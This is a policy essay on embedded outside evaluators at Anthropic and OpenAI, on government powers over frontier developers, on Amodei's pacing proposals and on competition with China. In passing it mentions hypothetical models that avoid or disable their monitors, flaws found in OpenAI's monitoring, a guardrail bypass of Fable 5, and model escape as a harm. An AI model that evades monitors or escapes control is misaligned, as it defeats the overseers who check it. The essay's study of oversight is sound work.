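OpenAI's own search for incidents covered billions of runs, so evaluators have to choose which records to read or have other AI models search them. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) notes that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used AI agents to find harmful actions and acknowledged that this had limits and biases. Evaluators who rely on such a search also have to test the model that runs it.

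### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, information covered by legal privilege, and details of the models' architecture.

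A model's architecture could matter to a judgement about risk because it may affect how easily anyone can monitor the model. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds architectural details because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them, after an internal review, when there is a strong enough reason. Binding agreements also keep the team separate from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

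METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may then say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

Even narrow categories of redactions can cover a lot of important evidence, as they did in METR's October assessment of Anthropic's progress. METR could tell readers this, so they knew how little of the argument they could check, but they still lacked the evidence to check the rest.

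Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Like METR, evaluators on the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions, but they get less information. Those on the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is to test models adversarially and assess whether they behave as intended.

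Anthropic compares the programme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He thinks the six will spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces. Bank examiners also work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot ask them to leave.

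### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and gave each a different task.

Apollo Research plans to have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess the company's four claims about subversion, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI will give them selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, records of flagged behaviour and the computing power to run their own tests. Access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

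METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

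Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, compares this to contract work, which seems right. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps to fix a training run is poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

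| Evaluator | Task | People and duration | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Unpaid | No approval needed, redactions in set categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | – | – | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | – | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's |
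| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers | Six people for four months | – | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run, then OpenAI's monitors | – | Unpaid | After redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in alignment tests | – | – | After redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | – | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of it public |

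### Less than an employee

In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of this, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the staff messaging service. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

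Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list, and can ask the company for a statement confirming something they learned informally.

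Apollo will get a wider range of checkpoints, training data and monitoring records than most ordinary employees are likely to have. But almost any employee can ask a colleague what went wrong last week. Such conversations matter because, before the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's on-call staff knew things that its leaders had missed. If OpenAI had chosen whom an evaluator could talk to at the time, it might well have chosen the leaders.

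Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can defend this rule as protection against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company some control over testimony about its own failures. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

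Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible organisations and nobody forced it to choose any. He also thinks the programme plausibly meets the commitment to independent assessment that OpenAI made in the White House Accord. But he objects that OpenAI mentioned the Accord and left out Altman's stronger promise, an omission that looks like a retreat from that promise. By contrast, Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what both chief executives described in September.

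### Who decides what the public reads

The companies had sought much tighter terms. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One of them said Anthropic's position in some of the talks had softened by 8 October.

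Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, though the researchers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while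 the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, as evaluators had been able to do in some earlier reviews. Under the November terms, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The companies have good reasons to protect some information, since a competitor could save months by learning how a rival trains its models, and some details might help criminals. The companies worried that evaluators could take this knowledge with them, so the talks covered having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This is a practical concern because METR now works with both companies. Thieves also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, although the key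 was only for public models.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions private to preserve the integrity of their tests. A developer that knows the questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident.

Confidentiality is hard to settle when a trade secret is also evidence of risk. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model is valuable to a competitor, but it also helps an evaluator judge how far the model's abilities may have advanced. If the company alone decides what is confidential, it can redact the evidence and leave the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is still an improvement if the evaluator has seen the evidence and has no reason to favour the company.

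No common rules settle these disputes. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter by evaluators that sets minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. OpenAI is working on practices for independent assessors through Appia and other standards groups, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. All of these standards are set privately, so a developer that ignores them risks little except criticism.

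### Money and jobs

Evaluators may also hold back for fear of losing money or future work. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture is in tension with that condition. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The evaluators' open letter argues that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses.

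Accenture is far too large to need Anthropic's fees, and investors rely on financial audits even though companies pay their own auditors. But American law bars those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and no similar rule applies here. A damaging report by Faculty could hurt a business that its parent company shares with Anthropic.

In May 2026 METR published a Frontier Risk Report on several developers. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models (METR). Refusing payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on access, which a developer can withdraw. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access comes at a cost.

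Goodfire shows how close the commercial relationship can become. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it believed it could do more good otherwise. Declining is some evidence of its independence, but an organisation that hopes for another offer might be reluctant to embarrass the potential buyer.

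The companies' own employees face a similar pressure. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who afterwards said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote on X that auditors needed real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and said Altman had overpromised and OpenAI wanted to walk the promise back quietly.

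Boise State Public Radio reports OpenAI's response to criticism of the programme but not its reasons for the dismissals, and the three people's concerns do not show that OpenAI dismissed them for helping evaluators. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could make colleagues less willing to tell evaluators something awkward, because they now know that a man who used to deal with evaluators has lost his job.

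### When a finding is unwelcome

Neither programme's published terms let an evaluator stop a training run or a release. An evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous has to persuade someone who holds a veto under the company's rules, or publish and hope that outside pressure makes the company stop.

If Apollo's team discovered six weeks into its work that one of OpenAI's training environments had rewarded models for avoiding a monitor, the best outcome would be for OpenAI to remove the environment and retrain the model. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at Miles Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described evaluation to NPR as part of a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding on a release.

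OpenAI could also dispute the finding, but it could not ask Apollo to remove a conclusion just because it was embarrassing. It could redact the details of the environment as confidential, in which case Apollo would publish its conclusion and say that readers could not see the evidence. If Apollo knew about the problem only from a conversation with an engineer, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, the public would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something but not what it was.

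OpenAI could release the model before the assessment ends. Between September and late November, it released one version of Astra, shelved a second and put a third on sale, so a four-month assessment could easily end after OpenAI had replaced the model being assessed. Apollo's agreement divides the assessment into stages, which should help if early findings reach the people who decide on releases. It would help more if OpenAI agreed to wait for those findings before releasing the model.

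If a company ignored an evaluator's warning, the evaluator could end the arrangement and publicly explain why. That would embarrass a company that had advertised the evaluator's presence, but it would also remove the outsiders best placed to see what happened next.

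## What governments can inspect, require or stop

An embedded evaluator can warn a company but cannot stop it. A government can do more, but only where a law gives it the power. In early December 2026, no AI safety law in the European Union, California or New York expressly let officials stop a developer from training a model or using one internally because they judged the developer unready. The EU could take a model off the market. The US government had cut off access to two models within days of their launch, but it used its powers over exports.

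### Five degrees of public power

The powers that governments hold or want over AI developers run from weak to strong:

- Receiving reports: the developer has to tell officials about incidents or risks.
- Demanding information: officials choose the questions and can punish a refusal to answer.
- Requiring audits: somebody outside the company checks whether its claims are true.
- Blocking release: officials keep a model from customers or withdraw it.
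- Blocking training: officials prevent the company from building the model, and so from using it internally.

An AI model can do harm without being released, so the power to block releases is not enough. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, so an official who could only block releases would have had nothing to block. That power would be enough for most products, since a new drug, for example, cannot hurt many people while it is still in the laboratory. The stronger powers depend on the weaker ones, because an official who receives no reports and cannot order audits will not know when to act.

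### What the laws allow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on reports. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send that office a summary of any catastrophic risks found in their internal use of models, so officials can learn of a model before the public does.

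Suppose one of these summaries described a model that had repeatedly tried to disable its monitors. If the company had broken its own framework, California's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 does not give state officials the power to order the company to switch the model off.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been close to a legal test of readiness, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final text without it.

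Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a federal bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting would replace all three states' laws with national rules, which suggests that the Illinois law covers the same matters. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, would let an official halt a training run.

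The EU AI Act gives regulators the broadest powers. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and, if these leave doubts, evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, which can include access to source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with revenue of $50 billion is $1.5 billion.

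The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, so officials may hear about a training run before it ends. However, the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so a company that kept a dangerous model for its own researchers could plausibly argue that the Commission had no power over it.

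| Instrument | Date | Strongest power | Whom it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Receiving reports | Developers above 10^26 operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Receiving reports | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
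| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Blocking release | Makers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | Six companies that signed | None |

The United States has no comparable federal statute, so its agencies use more general ones. In October, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and safeguards, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The commission is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law, so a company that had described a dangerous model honestly might face little risk from the investigation. Florida is seeking a much stronger measure, which would bar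 OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If Florida succeeds, that would come close to blocking training, but only at OpenAI.

### Promises made in Washington

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for the companies to adopt internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it but warned that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

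Federal agencies have kept to the same voluntary approach. On 16 October three of them published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks, and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

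The administration has tried to stop the states from going further. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Two months later, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but later died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

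### How the Commerce Department stopped two models

On 12 June 2026 the same administration's Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use). None of the laws above provides for such an order. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly establish which were foreign nationals.

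The government acted because a company it called a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's guardrails. The government said this gave users the abilities of Mythos. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses. If so, the government had singled out one developer for a fault that several shared. Within days of the order, Goldstein (2026) called the security concerns behind it "undefined" in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

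On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but his statement did not include any standard that the model had met.

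The episode shows that the US government can stop a release very quickly and can restrict a model's use inside the company. But the restriction was not a judgement that Anthropic was unready. Export law concerns who gets access to a technology, so it gave the department no reason to ask whether Anthropic's monitoring worked or whether its models were aligned. An American employee could have kept using Mythos to train its successor.

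The order is also hard to separate from politics. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for labelling it a "supply chain risk", and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). But the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few partners that the government approved. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

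### Bills that would add auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would set the first comprehensive federal rules for frontier developers, using California's threshold of 10^26 operations, and would put an under secretary of commerce in charge. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report incidents. The very largest would also have to hire government-licensed private auditors to assess their safeguards continuously, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

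Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model of licensed auditors, points out that the government could revoke an auditor's licence if its work proved inadequate. Fathom supports the bill but wants to fix a serious weakness by letting the government make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If officials must wait until then, they will often not have enough evidence until it is too late to use it.

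A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October had the same fault. The draft, which Politico obtained, would have overridden SB 53 and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model only if it posed "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of mass harm. Mass harm meant more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. Anthropic had asked for much broader government power in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of models with "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within two years would surely be significant, but a court might well decide that it was not imminent.

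After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would reconsider the thresholds and change the language on state laws. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act. But OpenAI's own proposed federal framework would not let the outside evaluator block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

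Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The original would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The outline she released on 19 November would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

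The industry would prefer one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and that some might withdraw from a state. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to any provision that would hold states back for three years, since "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia's argument is stronger while Congress has passed nothing, because a national standard protects people only once it is law.

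Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors must introduce it again. They will find the next Congress friendlier, since Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. But overriding a veto from Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, about 31 more votes than Democrats have in the House and 11 more than they have in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create some openings but is uncertain about the scope and timing of any law (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

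### An industry body on the stockbrokers' model

In July Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could pay for scarce experts from members' fees and revise its tests faster than Congress revises a statute. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment.

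The comparison leaves out the source of FINRA's authority. Federal law requires nearly all firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must also approve most of FINRA's rules. If AI companies could leave their standards body whenever they disliked a verdict, it would have far less power over them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do unless somebody also makes the companies fix the faults. The plans discussed in September also concerned tests before deployment, which would come too late to stop a dangerous model from working inside the company.

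### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has gone further than other heads of frontier developers in proposing limits on his own industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he set out three steps: embedded evaluators in every company, joint control of the pace of AI by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety while the US keeps its export controls. His second essay, of 30 November, offers "an early outline" of American legislation built on five principles:

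- Companies would have to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and the government could block a model that it judged unsafe.
- Evaluators with nearly the access of an employee would check whether the company's safeguards were adequate and worked as it claimed.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially.
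- The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not improved to match.

The last of these would give an official the power that no law in the table provides. Amodei wants states to be free to adopt stronger rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the regulations.

thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the first three principles would have much force. He cannot see how Congress could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. A company could write one that met every requirement and still left out what its engineers were worried about. The same problem affects tests if nothing follows from a bad result.

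On 30 November the outline was not yet a bill. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI challenged Anthropic to say publicly whether it would support a bill that would put the essay into law. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong legislation, because the October draft was the only federal bill it had promoted (Common Dreams (2026)). Amodei says he intends to make passing as much of his outline as possible one of his top priorities.

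### What a 90-day wait would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026)). Research would continue during the wait because staff could keep using the previous model. The slowdown would depend on how much better the new model was.

Suppose that a company normally builds a new frontier model every 120 days with the help of its latest one, and that each model makes research r times as fast as its predecessor did. If the company has to use the older model for the first W days, the next model arrives later by:

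delay = W × (1 − 1/r)

If r is 1.5, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 30 days. If r is 3, the delay is 60 days. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would cause a delay of between five and nine days. If new models hardly speed up research, r is close to 1 and the rule causes almost no delay, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near have little reason to oppose the rule.

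The wait would matter most if models could build their successors in days. If each model helped to build the next, there could then be about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait. But the rule would not limit how much more capable each model was than the last. As worded in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, it would also apply only to a "significantly" more capable model, so a company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that were each too small to count. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed its wait.

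### The charge that pacing is too weak

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI thinks that waits of this length would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement. He says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. He seems right about the waiting period alone, as the arithmetic shows. His criticism is less convincing for the proposal as a whole, because an agency could lengthen the wait or, under the last principle, block training altogether. Whether it did so would depend on the thresholds and on who ran the agency.

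AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several stronger rules. One would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training, which is three times Amodei's longest initial wait. Another would make them spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research because an inspector would struggle to tell it from capabilities research, and a company has little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety work if its competitors will be able to read it.

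Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject pacing in favour of a ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. According to Common Dreams, Sanders compared pacing to slowing down on the way to a cliff when the driver should brake. The bill had not become law by December, and it will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it. The pause would be easier to enforce than the ban, since an inspector can see whether a company is training a frontier model but may not be able to tell in advance whether the model will be superintelligent.

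Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue more fundamentally that regulators cannot judge models case by case, because no one knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. Companies, they say, would then carry on as before with "a stamp of approval". This objection is strong against licences that depend on test results, but weaker against a fixed waiting period or a limit on computing power, because neither requires anyone to predict what a particular model will do.

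### Whose interests the rules would serve

Other critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser at the time, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend regulation to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay, arguing that regulation made for companies that can afford many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

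Most start-ups fall below the thresholds. Almost none trains a model with 10^26 operations, and most of California's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A small company that builds video tools would probably have no duties under these rules. The rules could still deter a company that was about to catch up with the leading developers, and as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies. The FRONTIER Act would let officials adjust the threshold.

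Capture can also mean that a company persuades legislators to adopt weak rules, and there is better evidence for this. Anthropic's October draft would have removed California's law and let the government intervene only when disaster was imminent. If the company's main aim were to burden its rivals, the draft should have been strict. Anthropic has since promised to revise it, but the episode gives legislators a good reason to get technical advice from people who do not work for a developer.

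### Falling behind China

Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that his December 2025 order against state AI laws also rested on this argument. The concern is legitimate. Amodei himself says that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

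In the earlier example, a 90-day wait lengthens each 120-day cycle to 150 to 180 days, so the company loses about 73 to 122 days a year. If Chinese developers kept their pace and nothing else changed, a six-month US lead would last one and a half to two and a half years. The US could therefore stay ahead under such a rule for a while, but probably not indefinitely.

Amodei wants to slow China by stopping shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off its remote access to data centres, protecting model weights from theft and restricting distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. The AI Futures Project argues that slower progress in America would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

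This answer depends on policies that the US has not followed consistently. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. On 16 November the department acted against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. House leaders of both parties now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The administration is in a weak position to argue that the race is too close for safety rules when it has approved sales on that scale.

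An agreement with China would remove the problem, but Goldstein doubts that Beijing would join one. Compliance would also be hard to verify, and Anthropic concedes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

### Who would judge, and who would check the judges

Officials know much less about frontier models than the companies do. In June the Commerce Department acted on a weakness that another company had found. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that most of the institutions needed for OpenAI's proposed system, including qualified assessors, do not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build many of them.

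In other industries, governments that lacked expertise have hired experts or licensed them. Licensed auditors and embedded evaluators could supply much of the expertise officials lack on AI, if the law lets officials act on their findings. Some rules also take less expertise to enforce. An inspector needs far less to check when a model finished training than to estimate the chance that it will escape.

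Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. A regulator that could stop training could use that power to punish companies that annoyed the president or favour those that pleased him. Anthropic's June framework does warn against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power", and courts provide some protection, as the ruling against the Pentagon shows. The AI Futures Project points out that a rule on computing power would be hard to abuse because it would apply equally to every frontier company. The project considers a limit on each company's estimated risk the best option if officials are competent and honest, but also the easiest to use against a disfavoured company.

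Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would reduce the danger while still letting officials act before a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic got its models back in June only by negotiating with the department that had restricted them, and a company in that position has a strong incentive to accept whatever terms will end the restriction.

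## Whether society is ready

Careful developers cause fewer disasters, but society could be unprepared for AGI even if every frontier developer had working safeguards and a competent regulator to check them. A hospital that runs outdated software could still be attacked by someone using a model from a less careful company. An accountant whose employer replaced her with a perfectly aligned model would still need another job, and perhaps retraining. The public would still have to decide whether it welcomed the change.

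Society's readiness is too broad to judge as a whole, but at least five parts of it can be examined: defence against cyber and biological misuse, emergency response, support for displaced workers, competent public institutions, and public consent. Current measures of these parts usually cover things that are easier to count than readiness.

### How long defenders have

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so it can monitor users and withdraw the model. Users of an open-weight model can remove the safeguards and run it unobserved, and nobody can recall the copies. When a closed model gains a new ability, defenders therefore have time to prepare before open-weight models catch up and criminals could use that ability without safeguards.

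The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this lag for cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

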